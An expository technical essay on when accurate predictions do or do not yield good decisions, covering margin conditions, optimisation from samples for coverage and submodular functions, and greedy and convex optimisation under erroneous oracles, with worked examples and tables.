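Friedman (1997), in *On Bias, Variance, 0/1—Loss, and the Curse-of-Dimensionality*, studied programs that assign each case to one of two classes. The program estimates the probability f that a case belongs to the first class, then picks the class that is more likely according to the estimate. If the estimate and f are on opposite sides of one half, the program picks the wrong class more often, and its chance of a mistake rises by |2f − 1|, which gives the 0.02 and 0.8 in the rain example. An estimate on the same side as f doesn't increase the chance of a mistake, however inaccurate it is.

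In Friedman's simulation, each case had 20 measurements, but only the first determined the class. The predictor estimated the probability from the classes of the most similar training cases. The 19 irrelevant measurements made similarity nearly meaningless, so the estimates were closer to the overall average of one half. As the training set grew from 100 cases to 12,800, the mean squared error of the probabilities only halved, from 0.165 to 0.083, while the share of wrong classifications fell from 16.5% to 1.3%.

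Friedman chose the number of similar cases to average separately for estimating probabilities and for classifying. With 12,800 training cases, averaging 17 gave the best probabilities and averaging 7,953 gave the best classifications. An average over more than half of the training set can't be far from one half, but it is very stable and usually lies on the correct side of one half.

Classification accuracy depends on where the errors push the estimates. When one class was three times as common as the other, the overall average was three quarters, and the estimates for many cases from the rarer class ended up above one half. Even with 12,800 training cases, 10.5% of classifications were then wrong. Subtracting a quarter from every estimate reduced this to 1.6%, but Friedman knew the right correction only because he had designed the problem. He also warned that his examples were simple and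 perhaps unrepresentative. They were favourable in one respect, since the true probability was always 0 or 1 and never close to one half.

### How rare close calls make decisions better

Real problems include cases close to the decision threshold, and a margin condition limits how common they are. Audibert and Tsybakov (2007) assume in *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers* that the share of cases whose true probability is within t of one half, but not exactly one half, is at most C × t^α for some constant C. They exclude cases at exactly one half because either choice is equally good there. The exponent α describes how quickly cases must thin out near the threshold. With α = 0 there is no restriction, and with α = 1 halving the distance to the threshold halves the permitted share of cases.

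If no probability estimate is off by more than e, only cases whose true probability is within e of the threshold can be decided wrongly. Under the margin condition, their share is at most C × e^α. Each wrong decision has a regret of at most 2e, so the average regret is at most 2C × e^(1+α). For example, if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then α is 1 and C is 2, and when e is 0.05 the average regret is at most 0.01. Without the margin condition, the limit would be 0.1.

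Regret can therefore shrink faster than prediction error as the training data grow. Audibert and Tsybakov prove this under the further assumptions that the training cases are independent draws from the same population as future cases, the true probability varies smoothly with the inputs, and the inputs are spread over their range without very sparse regions. For example, with 20 inputs, a probability function with two derivatives, and α = 1, halving the prediction error takes about 4,000 times as much data, but halving the guaranteed limit on regret takes only 64 times as much. Regret can even fall exponentially with the amount of data, but this needs unusual conditions, such as no cases within some fixed distance of the threshold.

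Hu and colleagues extend the idea from two classes to linear planning problems. The margin is now the difference in expected cost between the best corner and the next best, and the condition limits how often this difference is small. They assume known linear constraints, bounded costs, independent data and a model that can represent the true average costs. In the basic result, regret falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training cases. If α is 1 and the predictions are accurate under almost all conditions, not just on average, regret falls in proportion to 1/n. Quadrupling the data then halves the typical prediction error and cuts regret to a quarter.

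A calculation in the paper shows where the gain comes from. The planner chooses an amount between −1 and 1 at a unit cost that is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1, and every predicted cost is too low by θ. The decision is wrong only if the true cost is between 0 and θ, where a mistake adds little to the total cost. The average regret is therefore θ²/2. For θ = 0.1, this is 0.005, while the general limit of 2B times the average error is 0.2.

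The assumption that the model can represent the true relationship matters in practice. Hu and colleagues simulated shortest paths on a grid of 25 junctions and 40 links, where the length of each link was a complicated formula of five inputs. A model of the right form did very well, and a flexible model that could approximate the formula did only slightly worse. A linear model did badly, and training it to ignore harmless errors helped only partly. Fast rates describe how quickly random errors stop mattering as data grows, so they don't apply to errors caused by the wrong form of model, which more data won't remove.

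### Measuring the cost of mistakes

These theorems give limits and rates, but a planner may also need to know how much regret a given accuracy would cause in a particular problem. Smet (2025), in *Simulating Classification Models for Ex-Ante Evaluation of Predict-Then-Optimize Methods*, estimates this before anyone trains a predictor. The method takes a problem with known answers, replaces some true labels with wrong ones at a chosen rate, runs the optimiser and measures the regret. Repeating this at different rates gives a curve of regret against classification error. The planner can then use the curve to find the accuracy a predictor would need for an acceptable level of regret.

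Smet tested this on three problems. In the first, a machine had to process up to 300 jobs of unknown priority. In the second, a planner had to fill a limited space with the most profitable items without knowing their types. The third was route planning on a real urban network of 2,626 junctions and 5,773 road segments, where the predictor had to sort each segment into one of four congestion classes. Smet used 500 sets of simulated predictions for each level of accuracy.

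In all three problems, better predictions consistently reduced average regret. Mistakes increased regret more when the classes differed more in importance, for example when an urgent job mattered 128 times as much as a routine one rather than 8 times.

Smet also tested whether the regret from many mistakes equals the sum of the regrets each would cause alone. For the scheduling problem, the two typically differed by less than 0.5%, because a wrong priority moves one job up or down the queue and has little effect on the regret from other wrong priorities. The sum was somewhat less accurate for the items competing for space. For routes it was far too high, sometimes more than double the true regret when prediction accuracy was low. Wrong predictions for two segments may each be enough to send the driver on the same detour, so the sum counts that detour twice even though the driver takes it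 once.

The simulated errors were independent and spread evenly across the wrong classes. Real prediction errors tend to occur together on neighbouring roads, which could make the regret larger or smaller. In all three problems, the predictions affected only a plan's value, not whether it was possible, so the curves don't cover plans that fail because of a prediction error, such as one that misses a ferry or overloads a van.

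### When decisions are more reliable than predictions, and when less

When a predictor's model has the wrong form, its predictions can have errors that don't shrink with more data. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, examine how such errors affect medical decisions that depend on a risk threshold. For instance, an American guideline recommends considering a preventive drug when a woman's predicted risk of invasive breast cancer over the next five years is above 1.66%. Predicting 5% when the true risk is 20% doesn't change the recommendation, because both figures are above the threshold, but the smaller error of predicting 1.5% when the true risk is 1.8% does.

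The largest possible regret is zero with unlimited data, a correct model and the right threshold, but it is commonly positive if the model is wrong. Dominitz and Manski find cases where a wrong model causes less regret with a moderate sample than with an unlimited one. If the model's long-run prediction is on the wrong side of the threshold, chance variation in a smaller sample sometimes moves the prediction to the correct side.

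Correct predictions can also lead to a bad decision if the optimiser combines them wrongly. Suppose the price of a crop is equally likely to be 1 or 3, and the harvest is 3 when the price is 1 and 1 when the price is 3. The revenue is always 3. If a predictor correctly gives the average price as 2 and the average harvest as 2, the optimiser multiplies them to get a revenue of 4 and rejects a safe alternative worth 3.5. Smet cites work by Cameron and colleagues showing that, when the objective combines related quantities nonlinearly, the loss from this mistake can be arbitrarily large.

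Decisions are thus likely to be more reliable than predictions when most choices are not close, when errors affect the competing options alike, and when the planner knows which plans are possible. Ordinary route planning comes fairly close to meeting these conditions. Any route will get the driver there, alternative routes often share many segments, and confusing two routes of similar length adds little to the trip, which fits the modest average loss in Seoul. Decisions are likely to be less reliable than predictions when errors shift the estimates for competing options in opposite directions by more than the margin between them, when a systematic error moves many cases across a threshold, or when a small error in a predicted quantity makes a plan fail completely.

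## Objectives that can be learned from data but not optimised from it

The 2e limit on regret requires every prediction to be within e of the true value. Learning from data rarely guarantees this, and usually guarantees only that predictions are accurate for most options like those in the records.

Suppose a machine has 30 on-off switches, and one combination of settings makes it output 1 while all the others make it output 0. There are 2³⁰ combinations, a little over a billion, and a predictor that always predicts 0 is wrong about only one of them. It is still useless for choosing a combination, because it gives them all the same score. More data would hardly help, because a million randomly chosen combinations would include the one that outputs 1 with a probability of about one in a thousand.

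The example shows that a very accurate predictor can be worthless for decisions, but it proves little about learning from data, because the objective is hard to optimise even with access to the machine. Someone who could try any combination on it would also need about half a billion tries on average. A convincing case against the pipeline needs an objective that is easy to learn from data and easy to optimise for anyone who can look up the value of any option, but impossible to optimise from the data alone. Balkanski and colleagues proved that some objectives in a family researchers routinely use have all three properties.

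### What it means to learn an objective

The usual standard for learning from data is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984. Here, an option is a set S, such as a group of people, chosen from n elements. A learning algorithm receives sets drawn independently from some distribution D, each with its true value f(S), and returns a predictor f̂. A class of objectives is PAC-learnable over D if, for any small ε and δ, the algorithm has a probability of at least 1 − δ of returning a predictor that is correct on at least a fraction 1 − ε of new sets from D.

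The number of samples may grow only polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of n, 1/ε and 1/δ. This rules out learning by brute force, because with 100 elements n³ is a million, while there are more than 10³⁰ possible sets.

Getting a numerical value exactly right is often too much to ask. In 2011 Maria-Florina Balcan and Nicholas Harvey therefore introduced "probably mostly approximately correct" (PMAC) learning, which requires only that

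α × f̂(S) ≤ f(S) ≤ f̂(S)

for all but a share ε of the sets. If α is 0.9, the true value is between 90% and 100% of the predicted one. Another common version of PAC learning puts a limit on the average absolute error instead.

All these definitions tolerate some bad predictions, and an optimiser can pick one of the badly predicted sets every time.

### Overlapping audiences

Singer's start-up worked on influence maximisation, the problem of picking the k people who will spread a message furthest. In the simplest version, each person reaches a fixed audience, and the value of a group is the number of different people its members reach. Suppose Anna reaches six people. Ben reaches five, including four of Anna's six, and Carla reaches four people whom neither Anna nor Ben reaches. Anna and Ben together reach seven people, and Anna and Carla reach ten.

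Such an objective is a coverage function. The audience members may also have weights, and the value is then the total weight of everyone the group reaches. Influence maximisation in general is more complicated, because people forward messages with some probability, but it includes coverage as a special case.

Coverage functions are submodular, which means that they have diminishing returns. Adding Ben to an empty group gains five people, but adding him to a group that contains Anna gains only one. In general, f is submodular if adding an element a to a set S gains at least as much as adding it to any larger set T that contains S:

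f(S ∪ {a}) − f(S) ≥ f(T ∪ {a}) − f(T).

Coverage functions are also monotone, since adding a person never reduces the audience.

If the planner can look up the value of any set, a monotone submodular function can be approximately maximised with the greedy algorithm, which starts with an empty group and repeatedly adds the person who increases its value most, until the group has k members. This guarantees at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the value of the best possible group of that size. No algorithm that looks up polynomially many values can guarantee more.

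Coverage functions are also easy to learn. In 2012 Badanidiyuru and colleagues showed that they are PMAC-learnable over every distribution, for any α below 1, which isn't true of monotone submodular functions in general. If accurate prediction were enough for good decisions, coverage functions would be among the objectives most likely to be optimisable from data.

### Choosing from past data alone

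Balkanski and colleagues call their version of the task optimisation from samples. An algorithm receives polynomially many sets drawn from a distribution D, along with their values, and must return a set of at most k elements. It can't look up the value of any other set, but it has unlimited computing time. It succeeds with factor α if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the returned set's expected value over any random choices the algorithm makes is at least α times the value of the best such set.

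Optimisation from samples counts as possible if some fixed α above zero works for at least one distribution, however conveniently chosen. Requiring success on every distribution would be pointless, because one distribution produces only the empty set.

Even so, Balkanski and colleagues proved that, for coverage functions, no algorithm can guarantee an approximation factor better than 2^(−Ω(√log n)) from polynomially many samples, whatever distribution they are drawn from. This holds even if the number of audience members also grows only as a fixed power of n.

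The symbol Ω means "at least some constant times", so the exponent grows without limit as n grows, and the factor shrinks to zero. Therefore, no fixed share of the best value, whether 50% or 1%, is achievable for all n. But the factor shrinks slowly. If the constant were one half and the logarithm binary, the factor would be a quarter for about 65,000 elements and one thirty-second for 2¹⁰⁰ elements.

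The theorem applies to every algorithm that works from the samples, including those that choose a solution without first building a predictor. A better surrogate can't overcome this limit, because the samples don't contain the information needed to make a good choice.

### How the proof hides the best group

The paper's appendix has a simpler construction for monotone submodular functions, illustrated here with round numbers. A planner may pick 80 people from a population of 100 million. The population includes 8,000 people who are divided into 100 groups of 80. One group is good and the other 99 are bad. Everyone outside the groups is a masking element.

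In a set without masking people, each good person adds 1 to the set's value. Each bad person also adds 1, but the bad people together never add more than 15. Each masking person adds 0.01 and takes away one ten-thousandth of what the good and bad people would otherwise add. A set with 10,000 or more masking people is worth exactly 100, whoever else is in it.

The good group is worth 80, and no other group of 80 people is worth more. A planner who can look up values can reach 80 with the greedy algorithm. The algorithm may start by picking bad people, but after fifteen of them another one adds nothing, so it fills the remaining 65 places with good people.

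A planner with only past data almost certainly cannot tell which group is good. The value of a recorded set can depend on which group is good only if the set contains more than 15 people from the groups and fewer than 10,000 masking people. If group membership is random, a set of 10,000 people contains 0.8 group members on average, and the probability that at least one of a million recorded sets meets both conditions is less than one in a billion, whatever their sizes.

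The data will therefore almost certainly look the same whichever group is good. Even with a list of all 100 groups, the planner would have to guess which one is good. The 80 people picked would include 0.8 good ones on average and be worth about 16 at most, a fifth of what was available.

Someone with that list could also build a predictor that counts every group member as 1, ignores the limit of 15 and allows for the masking people correctly. It would almost certainly be right about all one million recorded sets, and about nearly all new sets of the same kind. But it would predict a value of 80 for every group, when 99 of the 100 groups are worth only 15.

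The general proof follows the same lines for any distribution D.

1. Take any fixed set and divide the elements into groups at random. The set's value is then almost certainly the same whichever group is good. If the set is small, it contains too few members of any group to show a difference, and if it is large, the masking elements hide the difference.
2. Since this is true of every set, it is true on average of sets drawn from D. At least one division into groups must therefore make it almost certain that none of polynomially many samples from D depends on which group is good.
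3. For that division, the algorithm's choice can't depend on which group is good either. If there are r groups, the choice contains on average at most 1/r of the good one. At the size the planner needs, good elements are worth far more than bad or masking ones, so for at least one choice of the good group the algorithm does badly.

### The same trick with real audiences

The limit of 15 in the example is artificial, and coverage functions don't allow it in that form because their diminishing returns must come from overlapping audiences. Balkanski and colleagues needed good and bad groups for which a few members of either reach audiences of exactly the same size, but many members reach audiences of very different sizes.

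A small example of their recipe uses sets with one or two members of a group. In a good group, each member has one follower of its own, and all members share one more. In a bad group, the audience has a total weight of 4 and each member reaches half of it, with the halves overlapping as if chosen independently. The second member therefore adds half of what the first missed, the third adds half of what is left, and so on.

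| Members chosen from one group | Value in a good group | Value in a bad group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 6 | 3.875 |
| 10 | 11 | 3.996 |

Data on sets with at most two members from each group can't show which group is good. The full proof mixes more audiences of this kind and solves a system of linear equations to make the values agree for sets with up to log log n members from each group. Sets of moderate size almost never contain more than log log n members of any one group.

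The masking elements also rely on overlap. The proof splits each audience member into n^(3/5) equal slices, and each masking element reaches one randomly chosen slice of every member. A little over n^(3/5) masking elements will almost certainly cover every slice, so the good and bad elements then add nothing. The planner can pick far fewer elements than that, and they reach only a tiny fraction of the total.

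The first version of the construction needs an exponentially large audience because it includes a separate audience member for every possible combination of elements. It gives the stronger limit of about n^(−1/5). To reduce the audience to polynomial size, Balkanski and colleagues replaced the complete set of overlaps with a smaller one that is indistinguishable from it on any set with few members from each group. They also had to make the groups smaller, which weakened the limit to 2^(−Ω(√log n)).

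### Minimising instead of maximising

Maximising a coverage function exactly is hard even when an algorithm can look up the value of any set, which is why the greedy algorithm guarantees only 63% of the maximum. Optimising from data can also fail on problems without this difficulty. With no limit on the size of the set, known algorithms that can look up values find the exact minimum of a submodular function in polynomial time. Balkanski and Singer showed in *Minimizing a Submodular Function from Samples* that minimising such a function can still fail when an algorithm has only sampled values.

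For objectives with values between 0 and 1, no algorithm can guarantee regret below 1/2 − o(1) from polynomially many samples, where the o(1) term shrinks to zero as n grows. This holds for every distribution the samples might come from, even though the objectives in the proof are PAC-learnable on every distribution.

The warm-up example uses uniformly random sets, in which each item is present with probability one half. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 items are good. A set that lacks at least one good item is worth 1/2 plus 1/20,000 for each item in it. A set that contains all 100 good items is worth only 1/20,000 for each additional item. The set of exactly the 100 good items therefore has the minimum value, 0.

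A random set contains all the good items with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the data will almost certainly not include such a set. A predictor that adds 1/20,000 per item to 1/2 is right about every set anyone is likely to draw. It predicts the lowest value for the empty set, whose true value is 1/2, so the regret is 1/2 even though the average prediction error is practically zero. Someone who could choose which sets to test could identify all the good items in 10,000 trials, by removing each item in turn from the full set of 10,000, which is worth 0.495. Removing a good item raises the value to almost 1, while removing any other item barely changes it.

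In this example, a distribution that produced very large sets would reveal which items are good. For the general theorem, Balkanski and Singer again add masking items. If a set contains any masking item, its value depends only on how many other items it contains. The resulting objectives follow one of three linear formulas, depending on the type of set. A learning algorithm can fit the formulas by regression and train a classifier to tell which one applies.

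Tossing a coin between the empty set and the full set also achieves a regret of 1/2 without any data, so in the worst case the data barely help. Because of diminishing returns, the values of these two sets add up to at most f(S) + f(N∖S), where S is the best set and N∖S contains all the other items. No value exceeds 1, so the expected value of the coin toss is at most (f(S) + 1)/2, which is at most f(S) + 1/2.

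A similar problem arises with continuous quantities. A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, which means any local minimum is also a global minimum. Standard methods can minimise convex functions to any precision if they can look up values and slopes. But Balkanski and Singer (2017), in *The Sample Complexity of Optimizing a Convex Function*, proved that the number of samples needed for a non-trivial result can grow exponentially with the number of variables, even when the function is PAC-learnable. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization*, restate this as a limit of 1/2 − o(1) for functions whose values and variables all lie between 0 and 1.

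Here too, a choice that needs no data achieves the limit. The point where every variable is 1/2 lies midway between the function's minimiser and the minimiser's mirror image. The function is at most 1 at the mirror image, so by convexity its value at the centre is within 1/2 of the minimum.

### How far the theorems reach

These are worst-case results, and the proofs use objectives constructed to be difficult. Nobody has shown that real social networks contain groups of people who look equally influential in any small sample but differ enormously when they all act together. The theorems do not rule out such groups, and ordinary data would not reveal them.

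For coverage functions, the published proof doesn't give a useful limit at realistic sizes. It uses a very loose upper estimate for the value of a bad group, roughly ℓ to the power of ℓ⁴, where ℓ is log log n. With the unspecified constants taken as 1 and binary logarithms, the estimate exceeds 10²⁰⁰ for a million people, which is too large to distinguish good groups from bad ones. The limit becomes useful only when n has more than a quadrillion digits. The estimate is probably far too high. For the bad group in the table above, where ℓ is 2, it would be 65,536, while the true value stays below 4. Still, the theorem as proved describes what happens as n grows and doesn't predict what will happen in any existing network. The example with 100 million people shows that the effect can occur at much smaller sizes, at least for submodular functions in general.

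The ban on new trials matters more in practice. According to Balkanski and colleagues, an algorithm that can choose which sets to test, basing each choice on earlier results, can learn any coverage function of polynomial size exactly with polynomially many tests. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a company that can run small campaigns before the big one, though it may apply to a hospital that has only its old records. It also concerns a single decision made from a fixed dataset, unlike online learning and reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm acts repeatedly and sees each outcome.

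Knowing more about the problem's structure isn't always enough. The coverage theorem still holds if the planner knows exactly which audience members each person reaches and lacks only their weights.

Balkanski and colleagues don't prove anything about route planning. They mention shortest paths only as a problem about which one could ask the same question. A route's driving time is the sum of the times for its parts, and sums are the easiest objectives to optimise from samples. The theorems therefore fit the problem of Singer's start-up much better than his example of map directions.

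### Objectives for which past data are enough

An objective is additive if the value of a set is the sum of the values of its elements. Balkanski and colleagues estimate an element's value by taking the average value of the recorded sets that contain it and subtracting the average value of those that don't. Choosing the k elements with the highest estimates then achieves at least 1 − o(1) times the best possible value, a factor that approaches 1 as n grows. This guarantee requires that elements appear in the recorded sets independently of one another, which is often not true of real records. If a company has always hired the same two celebrities together, the estimate for each will include the other's audience.

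The same method works for submodular functions that are nearly additive. The curvature c measures how far an element's contribution can fall because of the other elements in the set. If c is 0.2, every element always adds at least 80% of what it is worth alone. Ranking elements by their estimated contributions gives a factor of about (1 − c)². Balkanski, Rubinstein and Singer, in *The Power of Optimization from Samples*, improved this to

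(1 − c) / (1 + c − c²)

for samples drawn uniformly from the sets the planner is allowed to choose, and proved that no algorithm can do better. The factor is 69% for a curvature of 0.2, 40% for 0.5 and only 9% for 0.9. It falls to zero at a curvature of 1, which is common in coverage problems, since it takes only one person whose whole audience also hears from others.

For monotone submodular functions with no limit on curvature, the best achievable approximation factor is about n^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors. The algorithm that achieves it needs a specially designed distribution, with some sets of size k and others of about √n elements. Half the time it returns the best recorded set of size k. Otherwise it sorts the elements into classes by their estimated contributions, picks a class at random and returns k random elements from it. For 10,000 elements, n^(−1/4) is one tenth, so the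 result is more a theoretical guarantee than a usable method. Qian and colleagues give the limit for coverage functions as 2^(−Ω(√n)), but this is a misprint, because it is far below the n^(−1/4) that the algorithm achieves for those functions.

Balkanski and colleagues call an objective recoverable if an algorithm can learn it from samples to within a factor of 1 ± 1/n² for every set, not just for most sets, where n is the number of elements. The usual pipeline then works, because the greedy algorithm run on the predictions still achieves nearly 63% of the optimal value. Additive objectives are recoverable under mild conditions, and so are submodular objectives that depend on only a few of the elements. The requirement is severe, since with a thousand elements no prediction may be off by more than one part in a million. Qian and colleagues show that it is enough for the predictions to be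 accurate along the path that the search algorithm takes.

Some objectives can be optimised without accurate predictions. With a unit-demand objective, a set is worth as much as its best element, as when a company needs only one good idea from a team. The planner can return the recorded set with the highest value. Among n log n random samples of the right size, at least one almost certainly contains the best element and is therefore optimal. Yet the objective isn't recoverable. If one person's ideas are always worse than a colleague's, the planner can't learn from the records how bad they are, but doesn't need to. Balkanski and colleagues also point to research on setting auction rules from past bids, where the results are mostly positive. In one case, a seller can get much closer to the optimal revenue than one would expect from how well the bidders' valuations can be learned.

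Richer records can help too. *Optimization from Structured Samples for Coverage Functions* (2020) assumes that each sample shows exactly which audience members a group reached, not just how many. The planner can then work out overlaps between people who never appeared in the same group. If a group failed to reach somebody, the planner also knows that none of its members can reach that person. The method requires much more detailed data and applies only to coverage functions. Other objectives would need their own kind of structural information.

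### Choosing only among familiar options

Rosenfeld, Balkanski and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Optimize Combinatorial Functions*, kept the ordinary records but made the task easier. In their version (distributional optimisation from samples), the algorithm receives m new sets from the same distribution as the training data, without their values, and has to pick a good one from these rather than find the best of all possible sets.

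With this change, learning and optimising become equivalent. If a class of objectives is PMAC-learnable, the algorithm can pick the candidate with the highest prediction. Suppose every candidate's true value is between 1 and α times its prediction, where α is now above 1. The chosen candidate's true value is then at least its prediction. That prediction is at least as high as the best candidate's prediction, which is at least 1/α of the best candidate's true value. Conversely, an algorithm that can reliably pick the better of two sets can also predict a new set's value by comparing it with many sets whose values are known. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that this works with almost no loss in the factor α.

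The predictor has to be right about all m candidates, so it needs more data as m grows. For a 95% chance that 100 predictions are all good, each must have about a 99.95% chance of being good. As m increases without limit, the task becomes ordinary optimisation from samples, with the same difficulties.

The planner can no longer find an option better than any of the candidates. Sometimes the planner loses nothing by this, because the candidates are the only options. For example, a social media platform that wants to promote a trending topic can choose only among the topics its users are already sharing.

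Rosenfeld and colleagues tested their method on this problem with a month of Twitter data. They described each of about 4,000 hashtags by its first 5 to 15 active users and tried to pick, from 100 to 500 candidates, the one that would spread to the most people. Their method trains a coverage function directly to rank the best candidates highest. Its choices spread to clearly more people on average than those of four other methods, including linear regression and adapted versions of the earlier algorithms for PMAC learning and optimisation from samples. Its results also improved steadily as the number of candidates grew, while those of most other methods stayed level or got worse. Part of the advantage may come from the coverage function itself, which also used data on who had retweeted whom. The published comparison is in average numbers of users, so readers can't tell how far the method's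 choices fell short of the best available hashtag.

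## How search algorithms respond to small errors in every prediction

In the impossibility results for learning from samples, the predictor was right about almost every set and badly wrong about the few that mattered. Suppose a planner has a much better predictor, whose prediction for every possible set S is within a small fraction b of the true value:

(1 − b) × f(S) ≤ f̂(S) ≤ (1 + b) × f(S).

Theorists call a source of such values an erroneous oracle. The set with the highest prediction has a true value of at least (1 − b)/(1 + b) times the best value, which is 98% when b is 1% and 82% when b is 10%. The proof is the same as for the 2e limit, with percentages in place of absolute errors.

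This only helps a planner who can find the set with the highest prediction. There are more than 10³³ ways to choose ten people from 10,000, too many for any computer to check. Practical optimisers therefore take shortcuts that rely on the structure of the objective, such as the diminishing returns that the greedy algorithm relies on. But predictions that are each slightly wrong may not have diminishing returns, even if the true values do. Hassidim and Singer (2016) proved in *Submodular Optimization under Noise* that no efficient algorithm can overcome this problem in general.

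Route planning doesn't have this problem. Dijkstra's algorithm only needs segment times that add up and are never negative. Predicted times meet both conditions even when they are inaccurate, so the algorithm always finds the route with the shortest predicted time. If every segment's prediction is within 10% of the true time, that route takes at most about 22% longer than the fastest one.

### A predictor that hides the best group

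Hassidim and Singer's proof hides one objective behind another, as in this example with round numbers. A planner may pick 10,000 people from a million. Each of the million reaches the same audience of 2,000, and 10,000 of them, the valuable people, also have one follower each whom nobody else reaches. The true value of a group is 2,000 plus the number of valuable people in it, so the best group is worth 12,000.

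A simpler formula treats everyone as average and values a group at 2,000 plus a hundredth of its size. Suppose the predictor gives the simpler formula's value whenever it is within 10% of the true value, and the true value otherwise. No prediction is then off by more than 10%. The prediction for the best group is exactly right, because the simpler formula would give 2,100, which differs from the true value by far more than 10%.

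A planner who could list every group would therefore find the best one. But if the valuable people are scattered at random, a planner who looks up a billion groups has less than one chance in 10,000 of finding one outside the band. Inside the band, a prediction depends only on the size of the group, so it doesn't show who is valuable. The planner ends up with a group that includes about 100 valuable people by luck and is worth about 2,100, less than a fifth of the best value.

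Hassidim and Singer show that, in general, no algorithm limited to polynomially many look-ups can guarantee much more than 1/√n of the best value when predictions have a fixed percentage error, however small. Here n is the number of people in the population. A planner who may pick at least √n people can get nearly that much by dividing the population into √n arbitrary groups and choosing the group with the highest prediction.

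The predictor in the example is contrived, because its designer had to know who the valuable people were and remove exactly the clues that would have helped. Ordinary training methods aren't designed to produce such errors, although a guarantee that predictions are accurate to within 10% doesn't exclude them. The theorem is also only about the number of look-ups, so it applies to an optimiser that treats the predictor as a black box, and not to a planner who could read this predictor's code and find the list of valuable people in it.

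### How small the errors must be

A fixed percentage error is too large as n grows, but errors that shrink as n grows might be harmless. *Maximization of Approximately Submodular Functions* (Horel and Singer, 2016) examines how small they must be. When the error b is n^(−1/2+β), for a fixed β between 0 and 1/2, an algorithm needs exponentially many look-ups, at least 2^Ω(n^(β/2)), to guarantee more than 2/n^(β/2) of the best value. The paper proves the same limit for coverage functions when errors are above n^(−1/3).

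For 10,000 elements, n^(−1/2) is 1%, but the limit of 2/n^(β/2) falls below 100% of the best value only when the error exceeds 4%. At an error of 10%, it still allows 63%. With a trillion elements, an error of 1% lowers the limit to 2%. The theorem is asymptotic (it describes what happens as n grows) and concerns the worst case.

The objectives in the proof also require the planner to pick more than n^(3/4) elements, which is 1,000 out of 10,000. With fewer picks, larger errors can be tolerable. Horel and Singer show that the greedy algorithm still guarantees a constant share of the best value if b is at most 1/k, where k is the number of picks. For 10 picks, this limit is 10%, so an error of 5% is acceptable even though it is above n^(−1/2), because the negative result doesn't cover such small groups. When k is larger than √n, neither result settles what is possible for errors between 1/k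 and n^(−1/2).

### Why the greedy algorithm loses ground

Suppose the best group of k people is worth 100 and the greedy algorithm has assembled a group worth 40. Adding every member of the best group would raise the value by at least 60. Because of diminishing returns, the gains from adding each member separately sum to at least 60, so at least one member would add 60/k or more. Without errors, each pick therefore closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap. After k picks, the group is worth at least 1 − (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the best value, which is 65% for 10 picks and 63% for 100.

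When each prediction can be off by up to a fraction b, the algorithm compares the predicted totals of the enlarged groups. The group it picks may have a true total as low as r = (1 − b)/(1 + b) times that of the best candidate, or about 2% lower when b is 1%. This 2% applies to the whole group's total, not just to the gain from the new member. With 10 picks, the best candidate would raise the value from 40 to at least 46, and 2% of 46 is about 0.9, so most of the gain remains. With 100 picks, the best candidate may add only 0.6, and 2% of 40.6 is about 0.8, so the errors can cancel the whole gain.

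Repeating this calculation for every pick gives a formula that Qian and colleagues prove for the true value of the final group. As a share of the best value, it is at least

(r/k) / (1 − r(1 − 1/k)) × (1 − rᵏ(1 − 1/k)ᵏ).

| Error in every prediction | 10 picks | 100 picks | 1,000 picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 0.1% | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| 5% | 0.42 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

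Horel and Singer's own formula compares predicted values instead of true ones. With an error of 1%, it gives lower figures of 0.54 for 10 picks and 0.20 for 100. All these figures are guaranteed minimums, and the algorithm will often do better.

It can really do this badly, though, even when audiences don't overlap at all. An example adapted from Horel and Singer has 1,000 places to fill. There are 50 stars who add 2 each, thousands of regulars who add 1 each, and thousands of others who add 0.0001 each. The predictor is exact with one exception. If a group contains all the stars and exactly one regular, with or without others, it leaves out the regular. This is an error of 1 in at least 101, or less than 1%. The greedy algorithm picks the 50 stars first. Any regular then appears to add nothing, while each of the others appears to add 0.0001, so the algorithm fills the remaining 950 places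 with others. Its group is worth about 100, and the best is worth 1,050. (In the published example, the predictor errs only if the group contains no others, so the algorithm would waste one pick and then recover. Extending the error as above repairs the argument.)

Here a cruder method finds the best group by taking the 1,000 people with the highest predictions when each is considered alone. Horel and Singer prove that when the objective has curvature c, this method guarantees (1 − c) × r² of the best value, however many people the planner picks. With a curvature of 0.2 and an error of 1%, that is 77%.

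The greedy algorithm also has a much better guarantee if the predictor estimates gains directly. Zheng, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Maximizing Approximately k-Submodular Functions*, consider predictions in which the gain from adding each element, not just the total, is within b of the truth. The guarantee is then 1 − e^(−r), which is 62% for an error of 1% and no longer depends on the number of picks. Requiring accurate gains is stricter than requiring accurate totals, because a small percentage error in a total of 40 can be larger than the gain from one more person.

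### Convex functions have the same weakness

With continuous quantities, an optimiser can follow the slope of the objective instead of adding elements one by one. Singer and Vondrák's 2015 paper, *Information-theoretic lower bounds for convex optimization with erroneous oracles*, showed that small errors can make this approach fail too. Its first example is gradient descent, which repeatedly moves downhill. If the errors put a small dip in the side of a valley, the algorithm can get stuck there, far from the bottom. A cleverer algorithm might escape one dip, but the paper's main theorem rules out a general solution.

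The proof uses a surprisingly simple objective. Take 10,000 variables between 0 and 1 and divide them at random into two equal halves, A and B. The objective is

1/2 + (sum of A − sum of B) / 10,000.

The function's minimum is 0, reached when all the variables in A are 0 and all those in B are 1. Suppose the predictor returns 1/2 whenever 1/2 is within 0.05 of the true value. A planner who doesn't know which variables are in A and which are in B will almost always choose points where the sums over the two sets nearly cancel. The difference between the sums has a standard deviation of at most about 50, and the predictor returns 1/2 unless that difference exceeds 500. A million look-ups will almost certainly all return 1/2, and the function's true value at the planner's final choice will also be about 1/2.

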